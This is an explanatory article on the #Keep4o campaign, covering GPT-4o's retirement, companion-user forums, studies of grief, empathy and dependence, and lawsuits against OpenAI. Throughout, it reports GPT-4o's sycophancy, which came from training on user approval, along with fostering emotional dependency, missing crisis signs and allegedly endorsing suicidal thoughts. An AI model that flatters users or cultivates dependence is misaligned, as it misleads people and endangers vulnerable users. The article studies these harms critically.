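# AI companion users and emotional attachment in the #Keep4o campaign

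## GPT-4o's removal and the people who used it as a companion

#Keep4o is a hashtag, and a loose user campaign around it, asking OpenAI to keep or restore GPT-4o, one of the models behind the company's chatbot ChatGPT. A model is the trained system that produces a chatbot's replies, and a company can swap one for another behind the same chat window. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025, put it back within days for paying customers, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Many of the campaign's most visible voices had used GPT-4o as an AI companion, meaning a friend, partner or confidant, often with a name and a stable character (a persona) that they recognised from one conversation to the next. Their grief became the usual way of describing the campaign. People still disagree about whether that grief deserves respect, shows that the model was harmful, or draws attention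 away from what the campaigners were asking for.

### From release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model handles text, images and sound. At the launch demonstration it laughed at jokes and coped with interruptions. That day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the launch in *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an account of the campaign eight months after the model's retirement. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default for 451 days, the longest run of any model excluding the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). So for well over a year, most people who opened ChatGPT were talking to GPT-4o without having chosen it.

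After an update in late April 2025, GPT-4o began to answer with excessive praise, even where nothing called for agreement, and OpenAI quickly returned to an earlier version, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* A model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests is usually called sycophancy.

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT without a transition period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, by the software developer Willison (2025), noted that old GPT-4o conversations reopened in GPT-5. Complaints filled a question-and-answer session held by OpenAI staff on Reddit, and by noon Pacific time on 8 August, Altman had written there that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had the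 model back, but users on the free plan did not. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

Users who paid for GPT-4o could still receive answers from another model. On 2 September OpenAI announced a router that could pass some sensitive conversations to a different model, whatever the user had selected. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-conversation when the talk turned to "sensitive and emotional topics" (Wu dates both statements). Someone who used GPT-4o to draft emails might never have noticed, but emotional topics were most of the conversation for someone who used it as a confidant. IT之家 describes a new petition that autumn asking OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o.

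On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT fifteen days later, on 13 February, along with several less contested models. OpenAI said it had already used feedback from GPT-4o's users to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that hardly anyone still used the old model, with "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day". It said retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use. OpenAI acknowledged in the notice that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", but did not mention companions or the lawsuits, some of them over deaths, that Tangermann (2026) brings up in *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model*. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using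 GPT-4o inside Custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the 0.1% figure at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. In a petition of 2 February 2026, summarised by IT之家, campaigners objected to the percentage itself. They argued that ChatGPT had for months been moving people to GPT-5 automatically, so that they had to switch back by hand, and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The point about free users is a good one. If one user in twenty had been able to choose the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the choice. That would still be a small minority, consistent with OpenAI's claim that most usage had moved on. But the figure is a poor measure of how many people cared about GPT-4o, and it doesn't show what they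 used it for.

After GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT, OpenAI still sold developers access to it through its API, which lets other software call a model directly. Some users hoped to preserve their companions that way. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of API shutdowns, lists 17 February 2026 as the shutdown date for "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API counterpart of the version in ChatGPT. Only dated versions, frozen in 2024, remained. Wu points out that OpenAI never issued a dated version of the later GPT-4o, so a user who moved to the API after February got an older model than the one they had been talking to in 2025.

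The oldest of these, from launch day in May 2024, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026. Earlier that month the campaign trended on X again, this time with a proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as a kind of archive. OpenAI went ahead with the shutdown. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported on 27 October that the models on the October list, including certain dated versions of GPT-4o, were off, and by 18 November OpenAI no longer listed the May 2024 version among its upcoming shutdowns. The list still had two versions of the main GPT-4o model, from August and November 2024, both due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced that date on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. OpenAI promises in its policy to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, and *The GPT-4o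 Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) notes that the company gave no reason for the shorter period.

### The companion forums

The best-known meeting place for people with AI companions is the Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which also welcomes people with AI girlfriends, best friends and non-binary partners. It had a little over 27,000 members when the MIT researchers Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues studied it in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), about 28,000 in October 2025, and about 48,000 by February 2026. Sources disagree about when it began, with *My Boyfriend is AI* starting its data at the community's "inception in December 2024" and a student newspaper column, *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it* (The Justice, 2025), giving 1 August 2024.

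The forum admits only adults and forbids AI personas depicted as minors. It also bans political discussion and requires content warnings on sensitive material. Members should report quarrels and stay out of them. Posts must be at least 95% human-written, except in designated threads. Moderators lock many threads so that only vetted members can comment. *How I Found Some Empathy for the AI Boyfriend Community*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, describes an unsuccessful application to become a vetted member.

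Rule 8 of the subreddit, which members voted for, bans discussion of whether the AIs are sentient or conscious. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote the moderators' explanation that such talk "tends to derail what the community is about". Chris, a member whom ACS interviewed for *Genuine connection Chris says AI wife improved his life*, traced the rule to early trouble with members who claimed that their own AIs were sentient or conscious. The vote did not settle the matter, and in November 2025 The Cut's *Mine is really alive* described the subreddit as "fracturing" over people who call their AI lovers real. The subreddit does not officially hold that the chatbots are alive, and many members probably don't think so either, though the ban makes it hard to find out what they believe.

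A smaller forum, r/4oforever, is instead for people who like GPT-4o, whatever their reason. A novelist who thought the model wrote better dialogue would fit in as well as someone who was in love with it. The forum is invitation-only and had thousands of members by February 2026. Its description, which Tangermann quotes, calls it a "welcoming and safe space."

The most direct evidence connecting these forums to #Keep4o is what members posted when OpenAI made its announcements. After the January notice, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI filled with mourning. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, and the AI relationships community is heartbroken* (2026) reproduces some of these posts, including a complaint that two weeks' notice was "a slap in the face". These people wanted what the campaign wanted, but they were not necessarily part of it. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is open to users of every chatbot, and some of its members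 have partners on Claude, a rival model from Anthropic. #Keep4o is a hashtag, and Wu's study of it draws entirely on posts from X. The campaign also had petitions, a vigil of thirty-odd people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February 2026, and, from late July, a coalition under an Austrian digital-rights group that demanded the model's weights under an open licence. Some people surely belonged to both the forum and the campaign, but none of this evidence shows how many, and findings about one do not carry over to the other.

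### What the MIT Media Lab study found

Most of the available numbers on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI come from the paper by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, most of whom work at the MIT Media Lab. They collected 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts, from December 2024 to August 2025, and analysed them in two ways.

The first was exploratory. A program converted each post into numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped posts with similar numbers. A standard test for where extra groups stop adding much gave six groups. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read samples from each group and proposed titles and summaries, which the researchers checked. Pictures of couples made up the largest group, at 19.85% of posts, followed by discussion of relationships with ChatGPT in particular (18.33%), dating and romance (17.00%), coping with model updates and loss (16.73%), introductions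 of partners (16.47%) and community support (11.62%).

The group on updates and loss is the one relevant to GPT-4o. It includes posts by people grieving over the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and others by people comparing models or worrying that a persona had drifted even though the model was nominally the same. It also contains a good deal of practical advice, such as keeping logs of important conversations, or having the AI describe its own style in detail and pasting the description back in when its voice changes. One post in six belongs to this group, which is a lot for a forum ostensibly about romance. The data end in August 2025, so this figure reflects at most the first withdrawal of GPT-4o, not its final retirement.

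For the second analysis, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 answer nineteen set questions about every post, such as which chatbot it named and what benefits or harms it described. Of all posts, 10.2% described a relationship that began unintentionally and 6.5% described one that the user had deliberately sought. The other 83% did not say. The most common unplanned route, described in 6.6% of posts, was ordinary productive use that developed into a relationship. This fits GPT-4o's long run as the default model, but it should be read with caution because the researchers also observe that members follow a script when introducing a partner, stressing that they never went looking for one, which makes them seem sensible.

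ChatGPT or OpenAI came up as the companion's platform in 36.7% of posts, compared with 3.5% for Claude, 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. The last two are built for talking to characters or companions. Replika's users have their own subreddit, which must account for some of the gap. Even so, it is striking how often this community chose a general-purpose assistant that was not marketed as a partner.

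The results on wellbeing are the ones people cite most.

| What the post reported | Share of all 1,506 posts |
|---|---|
| Clear net benefit to the user's life | 25.4% |
| Mixed effects | 2.4% |
| Clear net harm | 3.0% |
| Reduced loneliness | 12.2% |
| Improved mental health | 6.2% |
| Emotional dependency or addiction | 9.5% |
| Dissociation from reality, or confusion about it | 4.6% |
| Avoidance of real relationships | 4.3% |
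| Suicidal ideation | 1.7% |
| No mention of harm | 71.0% |

Posts reporting overall benefit outnumber those reporting overall harm by about eight to one, but roughly 70% of posts gave no overall verdict. The 71.0% in the last row likewise counts posts that didn't mention harm, and a post showing off a couple's portrait would not mention harm even if its writer were experiencing it. A user can also benefit from a companion while depending on it. The paper quotes one user who panics at the thought of losing a companion, grants that this may be dependency, and adds "but I don't care".

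The sample is biased in the same direction. Reddit's interface gave the researchers only top-ranked posts, and in a forum that exists to support these relationships, a cheerful engagement announcement will usually rank higher than a post about regret. People who gave up their companions, or came to feel harmed by them, have mostly left. The paper acknowledges all of this. The eight-to-one ratio therefore reflects what the forum's members post and upvote, and cannot be used to estimate how AI companions affect the people who have them.

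The researchers checked the classifier by putting the same questions to a second language model, GPT-5-nano. On questions that allowed one answer, the two models' answers had an average rank correlation of 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. On questions that allowed several, the labels both models chose made up about half of all the labels that either chose. This is moderate agreement, and the researchers did not compare either model's labels with human coding of the posts. The large contrasts, such as ChatGPT against Replika, probably hold despite this disagreement, but a figure like 3.0% net harm, which is about 45 posts, could easily change.

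The paper does not establish how many members are single, although its overview states that "72.1% of users are single" and concludes that the technology mainly serves people without human partners. The detailed results define this category as posts whose writers "were single or made no mention of existing human partnerships", so a married member who posted a picture of a chatbot without mentioning the marriage would count towards the 72.1%. In about 6% of posts, the writer said something definite about a human relationship, and most of these (4.1% of all posts) came from people whose partners knew about the AI. The study could not have determined how many members are single because Reddit accounts are pseudonymous, and the researchers list the lack of demographic data among their limitations. The paper has no breakdown by age or gender and no figure for how many members are neurodivergent.

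## What companion users said they had lost

After both removals of GPT-4o, users could still open old chats with their companions and get replies, but the replies now came from a GPT-5 model. The companion's name and months of past conversation were still on the screen. Some users found this more disturbing than an empty window. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", a remark that Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes from press coverage of the first removal.

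### Rui and Warmie

Lai studied posts that carried the campaign's hashtag in August 2025, some of which referred to a companion by name. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Lai interprets this to mean that ChatGPT was only the way to reach Rui, and that Rui himself depended on GPT-4o. Another user likened the new model to a stranger. Both were mainly upset about losing somebody they knew, rather than about a product getting worse.

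Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, found the same grief on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform also known as RedNote. Lin argues that even a fresh copy of GPT-4o could not have replaced the one a user knew, because the relationship lay in months of shared history. Every user had the same GPT-4o model, but ChatGPT supplied it with different text along with each message, such as the conversation so far, saved facts about the user and the user's own instructions. To the user, the model and this text together behaved like an individual. Both were needed, since GPT-5 had the history and still felt wrong. One person in Lin's account no longer wanted to chat with GPT-5 by the third exchange, then cried and laughed when GPT-4o came back.

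Ynetnews' *Users mourn as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* reports that Esther Yan, a Chinese screenwriter in her thirties, "married" a companion she called Warmie in a GPT-4o chat window in June 2024. By February 2026 the marriage had lasted about twenty months, nearly as long as GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT.

### Emotional support

People also missed being able to talk to GPT-4o when they were upset at night. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI describes users who remember it as relaxed, fond of emoji and quick to catch what they had left unsaid. They could send it a long outpouring at midnight without worrying that they were being a nuisance. A Xiaohongshu user in Lin's collection compared it with friends, who have to sleep and work and who sometimes look tired of listening even when they care. Another user there had cried for a whole day after the first withdrawal, and people replied that they had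 broken down too, or lost their appetite. In a later discussion, a comment that religion used to do this job, "bearing the suffering people cannot bear for each other", got more than 16,000 likes.

Some users said they had lost something that helped their mental health. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one person who credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Lai found similar posts. These accounts are good evidence of what the writers believed they were losing, but they can't establish that GPT-4o relieved anyone's depression, since people also recover for other reasons and may credit whatever was with them at the time. Still, someone who relies on a source of comfort will feel its removal whether or not it was treating them.

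There is also some larger-scale evidence of distress. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the thirty days before and after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and did the same for an earlier change to the companion app Replika, analysing 54,861 posts in all. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed an attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

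De Freitas cautions that these are markers in language, not clinical assessments. The thirteen-point rise in negative posts isn't a measure of grief, because it must also include people who were angry about other things. Plenty of users complained that GPT-5 gave worse answers or that they could no longer choose a model. De Freitas doesn't regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself. He thinks it can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient, but that the danger is how exposed it leaves them to the company's decisions.

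### GPT-4o as a disability aid

A neurodivergent Reddit user in Lin's collection valued "a space that adapts to your brain, not the other way around". *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) tried to measure how many people used the model this way. Duchesne and Xu advertised a questionnaire in December 2025 under the #Keep4o hashtag and on a subreddit for complaints about ChatGPT, and kept 645 responses. Among GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. Of the 78 autistic respondents, 87% said they could talk to it naturally, without "translating" themselves, and 76% expected to be less able to prepare for social situations if the model were removed.

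Nine in ten current users with a condition had looked for a substitute, and nearly 95% of them had not found an adequate one. Duchesne and Xu sent some respondents a second questionnaire in early February 2026, days before GPT-4o's retirement. Every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it did not meet their needs.

Duchesne and Xu disclose at the start of the report that they belong to the campaign and use GPT-4o as an aid themselves. Their recruitment matters more than their sympathies, because disabled users who had happily switched to another model had little reason to be reading the hashtag. The 95% therefore cannot stand for disabled users in general. They also compare the size of GPT-4o's benefit with that of antidepressants, but the comparison doesn't work. Their figure is a correlation between how much respondents relied on the model and how much they said their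 lives had improved, with reliance accounting for about 8% of the variation. Antidepressant trials compare people given a drug with people given a placebo, and the survey had no such comparison group. Its respondents also rated their earlier wellbeing from memory, many of them while campaigning to keep the model.

Even so, more than two hundred people with disabilities or health conditions said that they relied heavily on GPT-4o, and their reports are hard to dismiss. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that she thought it plausible that some neurodivergent users benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot or from using one like a journal. A person with ADHD who uses a chatbot to get through the day's chores may be worse off without it even if they have no feelings for it.

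### The missing goodbye

Users had no warning before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. One wrote a farewell to Hugh, "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid", and added, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". OpenAI had included a eulogy for GPT-4o in its GPT-5 launch demonstration. Of the 332 GPT-4o users in Duchesne and Xu's survey who knew of the eulogy, 308 called it offensive or uncomfortable.

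The fifteen days' notice in 2026 gave users time to say goodbye, but people can miss that chance even when they know the date. In July 2026, at least two large chatbot platforms in China removed the humanlike characters that users had made, on the day new national rules took effect. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) follows Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and works until nearly one in the morning. She knew about the deadline but had never found time to think about it. On the last evening she asked her companion what they should eat, and it asked for her beef stew. She told it to wait until she got home, but the message failed to send because the platform had deleted the character. Other users described an "emotional void" in Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

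### Whether a companion can move

Researchers usually compare GPT-4o's removal with two events of 2023. In February, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data-protection authority raised concerns about minors. The app kept running, but users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026). Soulmate, another companion app, shut down that September and gave users about a week to talk to their companions before it closed, Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Replika is the closer match because, as with GPT-4o, the chat window stayed but the character changed. The reaction to Replika's change was also stronger than the reaction to GPT-5. In De Freitas's data, the share of negative posts about Replika rose from 13% to 38%, which makes sense for an app that people had downloaded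 to have a relationship.

Soulmate is the better-studied case. In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks asked 58 of its users open-ended questions in the days around the shutdown. Most described the loss as a death, either literally or metaphorically. Lai, summarising the study, writes that people coped differently depending on whether they saw the companion as a person, an idea, a set of data, a platform or a mere function. Users who felt their companion was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who felt it belonged to the app mourned it as an irreversible death.

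A few users were disappointed rather than devastated, according to an article by Syracuse University, where Banks works. In the article, she warns that if other people don't accept such losses as legitimate, someone may grieve deeply without support. That risk is probably the users' strongest argument for respect, because it doesn't depend on whether the AI was ever conscious.

Lai places GPT-4o's users among those who could not move, and calls their situation "platform-bound companionship". If Rui is only Rui on GPT-4o, and only OpenAI can run GPT-4o, then a user who leaves OpenAI also leaves Rui. No other company's chatbot can replace Rui, however good it is, so the user can only press OpenAI to change its mind. Lai says this is why the posts contain few stories about moving a companion and many accusations of cruelty and betrayal.

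The argument fits the person who wrote about Rui. It is less clear how many others it fits, because every post in Lai's collection carried the hashtag #keep4o and came from a period of nine days. Anyone who had already moved a companion to Claude or Gemini had little reason to post there. When the Soulmate app was closing for good, most of Banks's participants saved the persona and recreated it elsewhere. OpenAI, by contrast, still had GPT-4o and gave it back to paying users within days, so protest was a sensible first step even for someone who believed their companion could be moved.

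Users usually rebuild a companion by giving a new model saved logs and style descriptions, a method that members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI were already recommending in 2025. Some people go much further. *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, by the Substack writer lilyofarrell, includes an interview with a woman who built a platform to keep her companion, Barry, after an update stopped him from saying "I love you". In China, some users exported chat logs of more than a million characters into programs on their own machines. Cheng Yu didn't try to move her companion. Like some other users, she thought that even a successful move would produce a different one.

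Both choices are reasonable. A description carries over the facts, pet names and habits that somebody wrote down, but not the original model's weights, which shape its replies to new messages. The timing of a joke, or the length of a reply to a one-word message, therefore depends on how well the new model can imitate the old one and on what its maker allows it to say. People could test how closely the new companion matches the old one, but whether the match is good enough depends on what the user thought the companion was.

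### Was GPT-4o warmer than its successors?

Somebody who misses Rui might go on missing him even if GPT-5 were just as kind, but many users also said it was less kind. Those in Lin's collection called GPT-5 "mechanical", "rigid" and "somewhat condescending". One of Lai's users, told that the new model was smarter, answered that a lot of smart people are assholes. The change in manner was real, since OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less sycophantic. It is harder to say whether GPT-5 was also less empathetic.

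In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to measure this with fourteen scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six about companionship. Each had ten fixed user messages. In one, a lonely retiree becomes dependent on the chatbot. In another, the user tries to start a romance with it. They tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. All three received the same brief instruction to be warm, helpful and honest about their limitations. Keeman and Keeman ran each conversation five times with each model, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier conversation into account.

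| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

The last column gives the probability of differences at least this large if the models did not really differ. For empathy that is about one in nine, too high to count as evidence of a difference. A study that is too small can also produce a result like this, but here the averages are very close, and the newest model is slightly ahead. A rough calculation from the scores and their spread suggests that GPT-4o led GPT-5-mini by little more than a tenth of a point at most. If GPT-4o was much warmer, this measure of empathy did not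 detect it.

The models did differ in how they handled danger. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who has a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But when the user described panic attacks, GPT-4o did better at avoiding harmful or overreaching advice, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users moved from a cautious model that missed crises to an alert one that sometimes says too much, and mistook this change for a loss of empathy.

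They also conjecture that GPT-4o seemed warmer because of the peak-end rule, people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moments and its end. GPT-4o's scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, so it may have occasionally produced a strikingly perceptive reply that the user remembered long after forgetting the mediocre ones.

The data give this idea little support. For empathy, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) was only slightly higher for GPT-4o, at 0.73, than for GPT-5-mini, at 0.63. The gap was large in crisis detection, at 2.26 against 1.03. But GPT-4o averaged 8.41 out of 10 on that measure, so most of the spread must come from low scores. This shows that GPT-4o had worse bad moments, but it is not evidence that its good ones were better. o4-mini had the widest spread in empathy, yet it never had a comparable following. Keeman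 and Keeman reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true, but they did not ask any users what they remembered.

A simpler explanation is that users were responding to style. Keeman and Keeman cite earlier research in which people rated GPT-4's replies as more empathetic than humans' replies. An analysis of the wording in that research traced the advantage to flattery, emoji and generic reassurance. GPT-4o's admirers also mention the emoji. These features could earn few points under a scoring guide based on clinical ideas of empathy, but users would still notice when they disappeared.

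There are several reasons not to treat the experiment as conclusive. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room to separate a good reply from an exceptional one, and no human raters checked whether the automated judge could tell them apart. The judge runs on EmpathyC, software from a company that Michael Keeman founded, as the paper discloses. That company stands to gain if clinical scoring reveals what users and developers overlook. The experiment also tested GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Even the GPT-4o it tested may not be the one people missed, since the paper's list of models gives no version and OpenAI's dated API versions are all from 2024.

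The test differed most from users' experience of GPT-4o in leaving out their conversation history. Keeman and Keeman sent scripted messages through the API to models that had no memory of any user, and the script did not change in response to the replies. The people who called GPT-4o warm were describing a model that could draw on months of their conversations. A fairer test would give both models users' own messages and conversation histories, then have those users judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

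## Why critics saw the attachment as a danger

Critics of GPT-4o thought it seemed kind because OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked. People like praise and agreement, so the training rewarded the model for supplying both. In the critics' account, some users came to depend on a chatbot that took their side, and when OpenAI tried to remove it, their distress helped force the company to bring it back. If so, the flattery that gave OpenAI a reason to remove the model also caused the grief over its removal. OpenAI has itself described much of the training, and nobody disputes that it reversed the first withdrawal, but the evidence that flattery made people dependent is weaker.

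### Training on what users liked

OpenAI shapes a chat model's manner partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and the model becomes more likely to write the kind of response that scored well. In choosing these signals, OpenAI considers, among other things, whether users like a reply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

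Users' approval also helped the update pass its review. The small group who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and followed the users' feedback. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

That update lasted only a few days, though, and Esther Yan had married Warmie ten months earlier. The critics' argument therefore covers her only if users' approval also shaped the ordinary GPT-4o. There is some evidence that it did. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026, cites people involved in the training who said researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the ones users preferred. They also said people inside OpenAI credited the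 model with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025.

Asking people to choose the better of two answers can favour flattery, much as a thumbs-up button can. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that training on human feedback does not remove sycophancy and may encourage it. So the evidence that training on approval encourages flattery is good in general, and OpenAI has confirmed that this happened in one version of GPT-4o. Any claim about how much of the model's usual warmth came from such training is an inference.

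None of this shows that OpenAI set out to make anybody dependent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* notes that the company denies having tuned the model for engagement, but still calls the result an "engagement trap." The critics' argument doesn't depend on intent, however. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who argued that people want self-destructive things and that companies like OpenAI have strong incentives to provide them. A company that trains on users' choices could end up doing so without planning to. But people also choose a chatbot because it helps them, and a record of their choices doesn't separate the helpful ones from the self-destructive ones.

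### From flattery to dependence

By August 2025 OpenAI had conceded, in a statement that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor on OpenAI's well-being council, told the Journal that the model was very sycophantic and "kept a lot of people glued to it", which she said could be harmful.

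The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most of them involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model for a long time, so most cases from that period would probably involve it even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. To show that it was more dangerous, someone would have to compare the number of cases per user across models.

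Delusion is also a different problem from attachment. Platformer describes a man whose conversations with ChatGPT briefly convinced him that he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. Sycophancy may well have contributed, but he need not have thought of the chatbot as a friend. Conversely, someone can be in love with a persona and understand what it is. One mourner in Gizmodo's article wrote of a companion called Marko, "He came from me. He mirrored me".

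The best evidence on dependence comes from two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in March 2025. According to the summary in Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down*, most people don't form emotional relationships with ChatGPT, but among those who do, heavy use is correlated with loneliness, less socialising and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

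One of the two was a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but they tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. The second finding counts against the view that intimate conversation is what makes people dependent.

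The correlation with heavy use appeared in every group. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum, so the trial cannot show whether heavy use made people lonely, lonely people used it more, or both. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also doesn't show whether having one is better or worse than having none. Participants spent four weeks with a chatbot assigned to them, which is very different from spending twenty months with Warmie.

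Clinicians were less surprised by the attachment than many journalists were. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist who runs a hospital in Connecticut, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people evolved to form bonds quickly, including with dogs, and that they also develop strong feelings for cars and houses. Stephanie Johnson, the psychologist who saw possible benefits for neurodivergent users, said chatbots appeal to people because being accepted feels good, and a person without human company might get that feeling from a machine. She expected healthy users to cope with the removal, but thought others could grieve as they would for a friend because they were losing the support they relied on.

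If Johnson is right, dependence is a reason to remove a model carefully as well as a reason not to build another like it. After the first withdrawal, Platformer similarly argued that people deserve at least several months to move between models unless there is a risk of catastrophe. The Star's opinion column *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025) argued, by contrast, that OpenAI should go further and draw a clearer line between a useful chatbot and a confidant. The columnist accepted that chatbots can help isolated people if they lead those people back to a community.

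Many users say that GPT-4o did that. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, said that her companion Jayce had made her more confident. Reports of benefit greatly outnumber reports of harm in the MIT Media Lab's study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, though the sample limits what this shows. Stories like Estrella's don't refute the critics, since a model can save one person and harm another. But a judgement of GPT-4o that counts only the people it harmed is incomplete, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people it helped or harmed.

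### The lawsuits

The most serious accusations against GPT-4o are in the lawsuits. In February 2026 a California judge ordered a group of suits against OpenAI to proceed together. The Journal reported thirteen suits, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported twelve. They concern ChatGPT users who died by suicide, attempted it or had mental breakdowns, and at least one who killed another person. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Their lawyers compare it to social media, saying that OpenAI put long conversations ahead of safety.

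By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. The families call it a product and say its design was defective because OpenAI chose to favour emotional intimacy over safety. OpenAI calls it a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability. In a separate federal wrongful-death case, Judge Seeborg refused to make the plaintiffs wait for the California proceedings. He reasoned that what OpenAI knew about the risk of users harming others might differ from what it knew about self-harm, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won’t be halted*.

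Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed their own suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as essentially false advertising, because the states say OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users and building dependency. Critics make almost the same argument about GPT-4o, except that the states also allege intent. No court has yet decided whether the states' claims are true.

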